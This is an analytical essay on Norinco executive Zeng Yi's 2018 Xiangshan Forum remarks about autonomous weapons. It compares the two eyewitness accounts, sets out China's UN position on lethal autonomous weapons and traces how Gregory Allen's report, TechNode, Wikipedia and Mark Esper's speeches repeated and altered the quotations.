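# Zeng Yi's 2018 remarks on autonomous weapons and how they have been used

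## What Zeng Yi said at the Xiangshan Forum in October 2018

On 25 October 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive of the Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco, spoke about artificial intelligence and war at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference run by the Chinese military and attended by foreign officials and scholars. He said that nobody would fight on future battlegrounds. According to the American analyst Gregory Allen, Zeng also predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the speech known in English in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). Other writers have since cited the remarks, sometimes in altered wording, as evidence of China's intentions.

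A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States still dispute the exact definition.

No transcript of the speech has surfaced in Chinese or English. Its wording is known from two people who attended the forum, Allen and Claudio Bertolotti. Bertolotti was head of research at Italy's Military Centre for Strategic Studies and had come to Beijing with the Italian delegation. He summarised the speech in a single paragraph of *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. The two accounts overlap less than one would expect.

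### Norinco and Zeng's post

China North Industries Group Corporation, usually called Norinco, is China's biggest developer of land armaments, according to China Daily. When Allen wrote, it was the third-largest defence company in China and the ninth-largest in the world by revenue. A Norinco (中国兵器工业集团) brochure lists tanks, armoured vehicles, long-range artillery and air-defence systems for the army, and munitions and electro-optical equipment for all the services. According to the brochure, the group had 223,000 staff and assets of 578 billion yuan at the end of 2024.

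Allen calls Zeng "a senior executive" and names the company only in an endnote. Bertolotti gives Zeng's title as "Vice-Director General", which looks like a loose translation. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' biographies, uses "Deputy General Manager" for Zhao Gang, who took up that post at Norinco in 2013. Zeng probably held the same rank.

His later career is uncertain. China Electronics's *财务报表附注* (2025), the notes to another state company's 2022 accounts, lists a Zeng Yi (曾毅) as the company's legal representative, the person who acts for it in law. He could well be the same man, since executives move between the big state groups. Norinco's chairman from 2025, Zhou Zhiping, came from its competitor China South Industries and had earlier worked at a state carmaker. But the accounts don't describe the legal representative's past, so the link remains a guess.

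A different 曾毅, usually called Yi Zeng in English, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI safety and ethics. The two are easy to confuse because the professor also deals with military AI. Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi*, a speaker's biography, credits him with founding a Defense AI and Arms Control Network, and Xinhua (2025) quoted him at a Beijing conference that discussed AI in armed conflict.

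### The forum and its session on AI

The eighth Xiangshan Forum ran from 24 to 26 October 2018. Bertolotti names China's Ministry of Defence as the organiser, while Allen thanks the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's research academy, and the China Institute of International Strategic Studies for inviting him. In *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*, an article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Yang Tiehu (2018) reported that there were more than 500 delegates from 67 countries and seven international organisations. He added that "artificial intelligence and the evolution of the form of war" was one of the forum's set topics for the first time. His article does not mention Zeng.

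AI also came up outside that session. On 24 October Major General Ding Xiangrong, a senior official of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, told the forum that China meant to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced militaries by exploiting a revolution in information technology and "intelligent technology". Terms related to "intelligent technology" appear throughout Zeng's speech. Chinese officers use "intelligentized" (智能化) warfare to mean a stage of warfare built on AI that follows the present stage built on information technology. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, treats this idea as the focus of recent reforms in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

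The session on AI took place on the afternoon of 25 October, in at least two parts. The programme text for the first part survives in NATO's *Simultaneous Session 4*, a page of remarks by Rose Gottemoeller, then the alliance's deputy secretary general. Xu Jie, a computing professor at the University of Leeds, chaired the panel. The panellists were Gottemoeller, Lu Jun of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Atsushi Sunami of Japan's Ocean Policy Research Institute, a professor from China's National University of Defense Technology, and Allen. Before Zeng spoke, the organisers' description of this panel had said that unmanned fighting platforms were already "in extensive use" and asked in which areas AI would most probably replace human beings.

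Zeng's name is not on that list. He presumably spoke in the second part, alongside the speakers Bertolotti groups with him, who disagreed with one another. Praveen Chandra Kharbanda, an Indian major general, expected robots to support troops on the battlefield but not entirely replace them, leaving humans with the primary role. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a Pakistani professor of international relations, thought AI was arriving at the tactical level but had not reached the operational or strategic levels, and he doubted that it would decide a ground war between two equally capable armies. Leonid Konik, who ran the Russian company ComNews, warned that whoever ignored the ethical constraints would take the lead. Zeng went further than any of them, at least as Allen quotes him.

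The forum has continued to cover the subject. In 2019, the retired Chinese major general Yao Yunzhu told attendees that having machines fight in place of people would avoid casualties but also make wars easier to start, the South China Morning Post reported. The 2025 forum included a seminar on technological innovation and the evolution of warfare, which Li (2025) covered for China Daily in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance*.

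### How far to trust the two accounts

Allen spoke in the same session, so he very likely heard Zeng in person. He puts many phrases in quotation marks but does not say whether they come from a recording, a handout or his own notes, or whether Zeng spoke in English or through an interpreter. His endnote to the passage deals only with Norinco's size.

Bertolotti's text is looser, as his account of another speaker shows. In *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a companion piece on the first panel, he reports that Gottemoeller stressed the close connection between intelligence and AI and explained that AI can help establish the size and position of friendly and enemy forces. Neither point appears in the text of her remarks that NATO published. He also writes that the extension of Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, to cyber attacks began with summits in Lisbon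 and Wales, whereas the NATO text cites the Warsaw summit of 2016 and the summit of July 2018. Gottemoeller may have departed from her script. Still, a reporter who compresses this freely could easily have dropped a striking sentence from Zeng's speech, so Bertolotti's silence on a point is weak evidence that Zeng never made it. The companion piece also credits a translator, and Bertolotti's quotation from Zeng probably passed through Italian before it appeared in English.

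### The statements one by one

| What Zeng said | Allen's CNAS report | Bertolotti's article |
|---|---|---|
| No people will fight on future battlegrounds | Direct quotation | Absent |
| Lethal autonomous weapons will be commonplace by 2025 | Paraphrase | Absent |
| Ever more military use of AI is "inevitable" | Part quotation, part paraphrase | Absent |
| Machines are the hand, AI will be the brain | Direct quotation | No such image; a paraphrase about AI changing the "mechanic system" of combat |
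| AI may take over the command structure | Part quotation, part paraphrase | Paraphrase, much milder |
| Supremacy in "intelligence" will decide wars | Direct quotation | Direct quotation, in other words |
| AI will bring "leapfrog development" | Part quotation, part paraphrase | Absent |

**No people fighting.** Allen quotes a full sentence from Zeng: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." The sentence includes no date and doesn't specify what will fight instead. Chinese has separate words for unmanned (无人), autonomous (自主) and intelligentized weapons, and Elsa Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the systems China advertised as autonomous or intelligentized had grown out of its earlier work on unmanned systems and missiles. Soldiers could be absent from the battleground but still control the machines there remotely, as they did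 with most drones in 2018. Allen presents the sentence as part of Zeng's expectations for "AI weapons", so Zeng probably meant more than remote control, but the sentence alone doesn't establish that. The closest remark in Bertolotti is that automatic systems will play a growing role in training and direct combat, which is compatible with many soldiers still fighting.

Zeng's forecast for 2025 is the most specific claim in the speech and the most thinly documented. Allen doesn't quote it directly, writing only that Zeng "predicted that by 2025 lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace". Both "lethal autonomous weapons" and "commonplace" may be Allen's words. Zeng could have used the technical term, or he could have spoken more vaguely of unmanned or intelligent weapons, which Allen then put into the terms of the arms-control debate. The wording matters because "lethal autonomous weapons"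 has no fixed meaning. In April 2018 China had submitted a definition to the United Nations that Allen considered so narrow that a ban based on it would be useless. Weapons that fit a broad definition could be everywhere in 2025 even if none fit China's.

Directly after the forecast, in the same sentence, Allen writes that Zeng said his company believes "ever-increasing military use of AI" to be "inevitable". After an ellipsis, the quotation continues, "We are sure about the direction and that this is the future." "Inevitable" describes the spread of AI in armed forces generally, which includes logistics, surveillance and planning as well as weapons. Allen does not apply it to lethal autonomous weapons or to the year 2025. It is less clear what "this" refers to, because the ellipsis omits the words that would explain it.

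Zeng's claim was not unusual on the broad reading. Yang Yi of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, who took part in the same session, told Yang Tiehu that the military use of AI was 大势所趋, roughly "the way things are going".

Allen quotes Zeng as saying that today "mechanized equipment is just like the hand of the human body", while in the "intelligent wars" of the future AI systems "will be just like the brain of the human body". The comparison fits the Chinese theory of stages, in which machinery first multiplied the strength of armies and AI will now take over part of their thinking. It also moves the speech from weapons to command. These are separate matters, because an army could keep human soldiers and let software plan their battles, or send out robots under strict human orders.

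**The "AI cluster".** Zeng's claim about command was bolder but more hedged, with "may" where he had said "will" about the empty battleground. CNAS quotes him as saying that "AI may completely change the current command structure, which is dominated by humans". Allen paraphrases the rest, quoting only two words from Zeng, and says the new structure would be dominated by an "AI cluster". Allen notes that Zeng "did not elaborate on his claims". The phrase could mean a group of networked AI systems that commands in place of a general's staff, or simply a large computing facility that serves the staff. Bertolotti recorded a milder claim, that AI will increasingly influence command and control and that military affairs will need regular updating as a result.

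Intelligence supremacy is the only point on which Allen and Bertolotti both quote Zeng. Allen quotes him as saying, "Intelligence supremacy will be the core of future warfare". According to Bertolotti, Zeng declared that "supremacy in the intelligence sector" separates winners from losers on the global battlefield, and that the support of AI is becoming paramount there.

The two versions probably come from one sentence that the listeners understood differently. English uses "intelligence" for both the ability to reason and information about an enemy, but Chinese has separate words. 智能 is the word used in "artificial intelligence" and "intelligentized", while 情报 is the information that spies and satellites collect. Bertolotti's "sector", which AI merely supports, makes sense only as the gathering and analysis of information. That was also his main interest in the companion piece, where he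 describes Allen and Sunami as also talking about AI's use in intelligence work. In Allen's report, the phrase comes between the image of the AI brain and the passage on command, which suggests that it refers to machine intelligence and means that the side with the better AI wins. Allen's reading fits the rest of the speech better, but without the Chinese wording it remains an inference.

**Leapfrog development.** Leapfrogging means skipping a generation of technology so that a country that is behind can overtake the leader. Allen quotes Zeng as saying that AI will "bring about a leapfrog development" and adds, in paraphrase, that Zeng meant military technology and saw a critical opportunity for China. China's State Council had already called AI a "historic opportunity" in its July 2017 AI plan and named leapfrog development among the plan's aims. Allen presents Zeng as echoing that plan.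 Yang Yi used related language on the afternoon of the session, urging China to build up "asymmetric" capabilities, meaning ones that do not simply match an opponent's weapon for weapon.

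## How Gregory Allen's 2019 report used the speech

Allen used Zeng's speech as one piece of evidence about what China's leaders believe. CNAS published his report on 6 February 2019. It contains sixteen numbered judgments, most of them about industry: talent, software and above all semiconductors. Zeng appears under the fourth and sixth, which concern the military.

Allen gathered the material on four trips in 2018. He went to the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July, the Xiangshan Forum in October, an investment bank's technology conference in Hong Kong in November, and Shenzhen in December. He met foreign ministry officials, leaders of the Chinese military's AI research organisations, think-tank scholars and company executives. He withholds the names of those who expected anonymity, so readers cannot check what these people told him. Zeng is a more useful source because he spoke under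 his own name in front of an audience.

Allen documents Zeng's speech less fully than another given the same day. General Wang Ning of the People's Armed Police told the forum on 25 October how his force used AI in Xinjiang, and Allen cites that speech in a note with its title, place and date. He gives no such note for Zeng's speech, and his endnote on Norinco's size cites no source.

### The argument

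Allen starts with Chinese worries about AI. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who was then vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature, told the World Peace Forum that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind. She wanted countries to cooperate against the threat. An official told Allen privately that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since states that risk no casualties may be more willing to attack. A scholar at a military think tank favoured something like arms control for military robots, but thought it would be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Xi Jinping has since given a similar warning. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI, quotes him calling that year for measures to "forestall loss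 of control".

In his fourth judgment, Allen writes that most of China's leadership fears an AI arms race but sees growing military use of AI as inevitable and pursues it aggressively. He adds that China already exports armed autonomous platforms.

Allen's most authoritative source for this is Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the General Office of the Central Military Commission, who spoke about closing the gap with the leading militaries a day before Zeng's speech. Allen also cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which calls for AI to enter defence innovation quickly. Neither goes as far as Zeng, who said that people would leave the battlefield and gave a date. In the words Allen quotes, Ding named only a goal and the technologies that would serve it.

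Allen judges that most of China's leadership sees increased military use of AI as "inevitable", but Zeng, the Norinco executive, is the only person he quotes using that word. Allen may well have heard it from others in private.

On the subject of command, Allen supports Zeng's unexplained "AI cluster" with a 2016 article by the Central Military Commission's Joint Operations Command Center. In March of that year, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The Command Center wrote that the match showed AI's "enormous potential" in combat command and decision-making. The article is better evidence than Zeng's speech because it came from a command body and anyone can look it up. But its claim is much weaker, because a commander can accept that AI has potential in his headquarters without expecting it to take over.

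Allen also compares Chinese statements with China's arms exports. China was selling advanced armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although he notes that many drones of that generation were mainly remote-controlled. His example of a drone with real autonomy is the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram model that the Chinese company Ziyan offered with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan had sold it to the Emirates, and a November 2018 news story reported that the company was in talks with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

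The evidence for the Blowfish's autonomy is a sentence on Ziyan's website, where the company says the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. The sentence doesn't specify whether the drone or its operator chooses the target. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned of Chinese drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", and Kania thinks he had a Ziyan product in mind. "Advertised" is the right word because, as she points out, nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how much it flies itself and how much someone steers it. In 2020 she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon". Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, reached a similar view of exports in *Compliance by Design III* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at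 the US military academy. He wrote that the armed drones China had sold abroad by then were not fully autonomous and worked mainly as remotely piloted aircraft.

Allen's claim about exported "autonomous platforms" is therefore true only if the term includes drones that navigate on their own and help with targeting. The claim gives little support to a forecast that weapons choosing their own targets would be commonplace seven years later.

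The sixth judgment is that China's government sees AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States. America's strength lies in stealth aircraft, carriers and precision munitions, and the theory is that businesses and politicians with a stake in these weapons will keep them funded. China has less to protect. Its military spending tripled between 2007 and 2017, and many of its weapons were generally considered obsolete. Allen's example is China's work on cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that could threaten American carriers.

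Allen's sixth judgment does not depend on Zeng's speech. Much of the reasoning is Allen's own or comes from an unnamed think-tank scholar, and Zeng's only contribution is to echo the State Council's plan. The passage of the plan that Allen quotes in his notes links leapfrog development to national competitiveness in general, whereas Zeng applied it to military technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, had already made that point. A year before Zeng's speech, Liu called military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

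### Did Zeng speak for China?

Allen introduces the sentence about empty battlegrounds as a description of "his company's (and China's) expectations". Allen added the reference to China. In the words that survive from the speech, Zeng attributes beliefs only to his company.

There are still decent grounds for the extension. The state owns Norinco, and Mako describes how Communist Party committees inside the big arms groups shape their priorities. A senior Norinco manager was unlikely to contradict the state in front of foreign officers at the military's own forum.

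His views also resemble what Chinese military writers have published since. Some of the experts Bresnick read expected autonomous machines to greatly reduce the number of people on the battlefield. Takagi found articles in which writers predict that AI will take over command in stages, first improving a commander's decisions, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decision-making in battle. That last stage is close to Zeng's AI cluster.

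However, Norinco sells weapons, and a company that hopes to sell autonomous ones benefits when armies believe they are inevitable. Zeng therefore had a commercial reason to call the trend inevitable before a Beijing audience that included foreign officials, whether or not the PLA had decided anything. There was also no official doctrine to compare his remarks with. Kania noted in 2020 that the Central Military Commission had released no formal strategy for military AI, and in 2024 Bresnick could still find no official guidance on how the PLA meant to fight an intelligentized war. Allen warns at the start that generalising about China's leadership is "inherently presumptuous and essentially guaranteed to oversimplify", and the parenthesis is an example of that risk.

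Jinghan Zeng (2020), a scholar of Chinese politics, makes a broader objection in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. He counts Allen's report among the analyses of an "AI race" and argues that such work mistakes competition among domestic interests for a single national strategy. In his view, enthusiasm for a central slogan is often a political performance. Using Chinese documents and fieldwork, he found that 14 provinces had announced 20 AI plans before the State Council issued its own in 2017. Some of them then relabelled old plans as answers to Beijing's call to benefit from central support. Eleven provincial-level governments set 2020 targets for their core AI industries that totalled 344 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion.

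Zeng Yi's "leapfrog development" was a slogan of this kind, and he may have used it for the same reason. The comparison is limited, because Jinghan Zeng studied provinces, start-ups and internet companies, which the party controls less tightly than arms makers. Jinghan Zeng also accepts that rivalry with other great powers shaped the central government's thinking.

Bresnick's research gives more direct evidence of whether other people in Chinese defence shared the executive's confidence. He searched a Chinese database for academic papers from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

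Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Several authors did not trust the technology, because people could not explain its outputs or be sure of controlling it, and it could not tell combatants from civilians. Others worried about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military records existed only on paper, and several authors pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had little combat experience to train a weapon on. Testing was also a problem, since nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

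Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts were. He adds that their authors may not have known about secret programmes and that censorship may have removed some opinions. Most of the authors still hoped AI would let China overtake the American military. But engineers in Zeng's industry were publishing reservations within a few years of his speech, and neither Allen nor Bertolotti records Zeng expressing any.

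Takagi, a Japanese colonel, used a more official source, the *PLA Daily*, which belongs to the Central Military Commission. He examined all the articles on military theory, about 370, that it printed in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. He wanted to know whether the PLA was overlooking AI's weaknesses, as some American experts had suggested, and he concluded that it was not. The writers warned of weapons escaping control, faulty training data, unintended first strikes and battles moving faster than politicians could follow. Some insisted that humans would dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi nonetheless believes that the PLA is betting on AI, because it expects new forms of war in which the side that designs the rules will win.

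The PLA also has a political reason to be wary of an AI cluster. Kania (2018) argues in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that an army reluctant to give its own officers much freedom will be even more reluctant to give it to machines. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and it needs to know that its weapons will obey. Kania recalls a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Party.

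Zeng's speech was at the confident end of Chinese military opinion. Many officers and engineers shared his belief that machines would do more of the fighting, but they disagreed about how much command should pass to AI. Neither Bresnick nor Takagi reports anyone else predicting that autonomous weapons would be common by 2025, so the forecast is evidence only of what one executive was prepared to say in public.

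### China's position at the UN

Six months before the speech, Chinese diplomats had called for a ban on weapons with the same name as those in Zeng's forecast. On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, that it wished to negotiate a protocol against the use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed China among 26 states in favour of a ban. The delegation stressed, however, that it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would leave countries free to develop and build them. Kania noticed that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the delegation's statement.

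A position paper that China had submitted two days earlier gave lethal autonomous weapons five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human being intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
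- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, few weapons qualify. A drone that hunts tanks without any human help would not qualify if it had an off switch or could tell a tank from a bus. In 2011, the Chinese military's own dictionary had defined an AI weapon far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

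Allen thought this "bizarrely narrow" definition made the ban useless, and that China had won favourable press for supporting restrictions that would not affect its own programmes. He saw this as the strongest sign that Chinese officials might be insincere about arms races, although he acknowledged that states have often lamented such races while taking part in them. Kania's 2020 paper explains why the ban would be useless. No military seems to want a weapon its operators can't stop, and a weapon that strikes indiscriminately would already break the law of armed conflict.

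The Chinese delegates interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) did not regard the definition as narrow. They expected that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That is a fair answer on autonomy, but it does not address the main complaint that a weapon without oversight would still fall outside the ban if it had an off switch or could recognise a civilian.

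Qiao-Franco and Bode offer an explanation other than insincerity. They trace China's ambivalence to economic, scientific, military and diplomatic actors whose practices pull its position in different directions. Zeng's speech fits that account fairly well, because a government trying to hide its plans behind a diplomatic formula would have had little reason to let an arms executive predict autonomous weapons at its own military's forum. China also offered more than other powers did. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compared three leading developers and found that China gave a ban "qualified" support, while Russia opposed any binding instrument and the United States stressed the humanitarian benefits that autonomy might bring.

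In a July 2022 working paper, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into two classes. "Unacceptable" systems have all five characteristics, which settled whether a weapon had to have every one on the list, and states could ban them by treaty. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control". People can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. Each state would regulate these according to its own circumstances. The change brought into the discussion weapons that the 2018 definition had left out, but it did not widen the proposed ban. A weapon that attacks without human control, but distinguishes between targets and never learns anything new, belongs to neither class.

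In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, its statement for the tenth Xiangshan Forum, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw "parallels" with its own approach, which also prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The resemblance is in the structure. The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people directly or behaves unpredictably, including many with an off switch.

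China has kept to its position since. Mako reports in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that the five cumulative criteria stayed the same through the expert group's 2025 sessions. In October 2025 China said it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on definitions and scope. In November, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group to finish its work on the elements of an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In a paper submitted later that month, China (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for the subject and hoped for progress "as soon as possible", but did not mention a ban.

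## How later writers repeated and changed the remarks

The first news story about Allen's report did not mention Zeng. *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019) appeared on the American technology site The Verge on 6 February 2019, the day CNAS published the report. It led with Chinese fears of an unintended conflict, and its main example came from an anonymous Chinese official who had spoken to Allen. In it, one side sends a drone into contested airspace and thinks little of it, because no pilot can die. The other side shoots it down for the same reason, and neither knows what message the other meant to send.

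In the article, Allen also told Vincent that China was "more aggressive" than the United States about bringing autonomy close to the use of lethal force. He cited Ziyan's Blowfish A2 drone as evidence, not Norinco's expectations for 2025. The article illustrates leapfrogging with a civilian example, Chinese consumers who went straight to mobile phones without ever having a landline.

### PAX had the report and did not quote Zeng

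PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Its April 2019 report *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) surveyed military AI in seven countries. The chapter on China cites Allen's report three times but never for Zeng, although an arms executive who predicted such weapons within seven years would seem an obvious person for PAX to quote. The citations are for the number of researchers at the AI company SenseTime, the phrase "next generation stealth drones", and a 2018 white paper in which a Chinese government research academy urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races.

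The chapter does quote a Norinco spokesman, who had told Jane's International Defence Review that "limitations on machine vision and intelligent behaviour" made it hard to field autonomous ground vehicles. Jane's printed this about six months after Zeng's speech. The spokesman was describing present obstacles, while Zeng was talking about a date some years off, so both could be right. Still, anyone who read only Zeng's remarks would think the company was far more confident than its spokesman sounded.

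In November 2019, *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) ranked 50 arms producers by how much their work on autonomy worried PAX. Norinco's entry lists four ground robots but is blank where other companies' policies or statements appear. One of the robots, the Cavalry, carries a machine gun and two rocket launchers. Slijper understood it to be highly autonomous, but with a human operator in charge. PAX had found Chinese companies very difficult, "if not impossible", to reach by email. Zeng's speech, as a public statement by a senior manager, would have helped to fill the gap, but the main text doesn't mention it.

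PAX may have overlooked the speech or preferred to write about products. Slijper also had reason to distrust such statements. He warns that manufacturers long treated "fully autonomous" as a selling point, that some called merely automated products autonomous, and that many began to stress human control once the public debate started. On that view, an arms executive's language reflects what customers want to hear as well as what the company can build.

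### The versions in TechNode and Wikipedia

Zeng's remarks did appear alongside PAX's work at the end of August 2019, in an article by Christopher Udemans for TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. The article discussed PAX's *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies, and the danger that Chinese firms would become complicit in building killer robots. PAX had rated SenseTime and the facial recognition company Yitu as being of "high concern". Udemans used Zeng's remarks to show where the arms industry thought war was heading.

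He quotes the sentence about no people fighting exactly as Allen does. He then writes that Zeng predicted autonomous weapons would be "ubiquitous on the world's battlegrounds" by 2025, and ends with a second quotation, "We are sure about the direction and that this is the future."

Udemans names no source for this, but he almost certainly relied on Allen, directly or through someone else. Both quotations match Allen's word for word, which would be unlikely if a second listener had taken separate notes, and Udemans, like Allen, calls Zeng "a senior executive". He had interviewed Elsa Kania, then Allen's colleague at CNAS, but nothing in the article suggests that she supplied the quotations.

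Wikipedia's article on lethal autonomous weapons cites Allen's report. According to the footnote, an editor consulted the report on 11 March 2019, so the passage probably dates from about then, before TechNode's article. Older versions reported two separate statements, that there would be no people fighting and that the use of lethal autonomous weapons in warfare was "inevitable". By December 2026 editors had joined the two with a colon, so the weapons' inevitability now reads as the reason no people will be fighting. After the quotation about empty battlegrounds, the sentence continues "the use of LAWS being 'inevitable'", where LAWS is short for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

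| | Allen, February 2019 | TechNode, August 2019 | Wikipedia, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people fighting | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted |
| Forecast for 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons "commonplace" | Autonomous weapons "ubiquitous" | Absent |
| What is "inevitable" | Ever more military use of AI | Word absent | Use of lethal autonomous weapons |
| "This is the future" | Follows the remark on military AI | Follows the forecast for 2025 | Absent |
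| Source given | Zeng's speech | None | Allen |

### What the changes do to the meaning

Udemans made two changes to the forecast. He replaced "commonplace" with "ubiquitous", which makes it harder to fulfil because ubiquitous weapons are everywhere, while weapons that no longer surprise anybody could still be limited to a few rich armies. He also dropped "lethal", which makes the forecast easier to fulfil. For example, Slijper describes SeaRAM, a missile system for warships that can detect, track and engage incoming threats by itself. It is an autonomous weapon on a broad reading, although few people would picture it when they hear of killer robots. Allen had already paraphrased the forecast, so Udemans's version is a paraphrase of a paraphrase, and neither change is evidence of Zeng's own words.

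The order of the quotations matters more. In Allen's text, "this is the future" comes after Zeng's remark about the growing military use of AI. Udemans leaves that remark out and puts the quotation straight after the forecast. The quoted words are the same, but they now express Zeng's certainty about autonomous weapons on every battlefield by 2025 instead of Norinco's certainty about a general trend.

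Wikipedia's editors made a similar change with "inevitable", and it has a larger effect. An official can believe that armies will use ever more AI and still want to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Chinese diplomats told the UN roughly this in 2018, though they defined the weapons narrowly. Zeng's remarks as Allen worded them are therefore consistent with his government's stated position. In Wikipedia's version, Zeng dismisses the ban that his government said it wanted, and a reader could easily take this as proof that the diplomats were lying.

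The encyclopedia also omits the forecast's date, 2025, so readers cannot check it against events. Someone who reads the sentence in December 2026 will assume that it still refers to some later time and will not know that Zeng, by Allen's account, set a deadline that has passed.

The shift from presenting the remarks as a company's view to presenting them as China's began with Allen's parenthesis, "(and China's)". The Wikipedia article makes the same shift by placing the passage among examples about governments: an Israeli minister on his country's military robots, an American allegation about a Russian nuclear torpedo, and a Pentagon agency's plans for drone swarms. Zeng is the example for China. The next sentence calls his remark "an interesting statement", given that critics had accused China of selling drones that could attack without human oversight.

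The Argentine army's engineering school, the Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército, published a Spanish-language summary of American news about Chinese drones. *China exporta sistemas autónomos letales* cites unnamed experts for the claim that China considers military AI inevitable. The claim is correctly about AI in military systems generally, but it attributes the belief to the whole country, whereas Allen had attributed it to "most of China's leadership". The experts are probably Allen, or people who had read him.

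### Esper's criticism in November 2019

The American news was a speech by Mark Esper, then US defence secretary. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, he spoke on 5 November 2019 at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* quotes his careful statement that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out "lethal targeted strikes".

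Later writers soon dropped the word "advertised" and turned a company's sales claim, which Esper had reported as a sales claim, into a fact about what the drones can do. In Defense One's *SecDef* (2019), Patrick Tucker kept the word in his first sentence but wrote in his second that Esper had "acknowledged" Chinese sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". Asia Times (2019) repeated both sentences almost word for word and credited Tucker. Wikipedia's editors cite Asia Times but now write that the drones can engage targets "without human oversight", leaving out "little or". They have also removed Esper's name and now say only that China "was criticised".

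Placed next to each other, Zeng and Esper look like two witnesses from opposite sides who confirm the same thing. They probably aren't independent, because much of what Esper said resembles Allen's report:

- Breaking Defense (2019) quotes Esper as saying that China "believes it can leapfrog our current technology". This is close to Allen's sixth judgment.
- Esper's example was China's investment in cheap, long-range unmanned submarines as a counter to American naval power. Allen had used the same example for the same point.
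- Esper said China was preparing to export its "next-generation stealth UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles), nearly the phrase that Slijper and colleagues had taken from Allen.
- His description of the armed drones follows what Allen had told The Verge in February, that Ziyan advertised the Blowfish as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes".

Four such matches make it very likely that Esper or his speechwriters had used Allen's work. Allen himself became a Pentagon AI official. As defence secretary, Esper could consult intelligence agencies and may have known much more than he said. But his public statements add no evidence about Zeng, and little about Chinese drones beyond what Allen had already published.

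The speech reached TechNode and Wikipedia only through Allen's account, and the criticism that Wikipedia's editors placed beside it probably came from the same report. None of these later writers used Bertolotti's account. Allen's remarks to Vincent help explain why they relied on a single report. He said that American officials knew less about Chinese thinking than Chinese officials knew about American thinking, partly because many Chinese policy documents never appear in English. Few of the people who wanted a Chinese view on autonomous weapons could have looked for another one.

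### Arguments for a ban and for keeping pace

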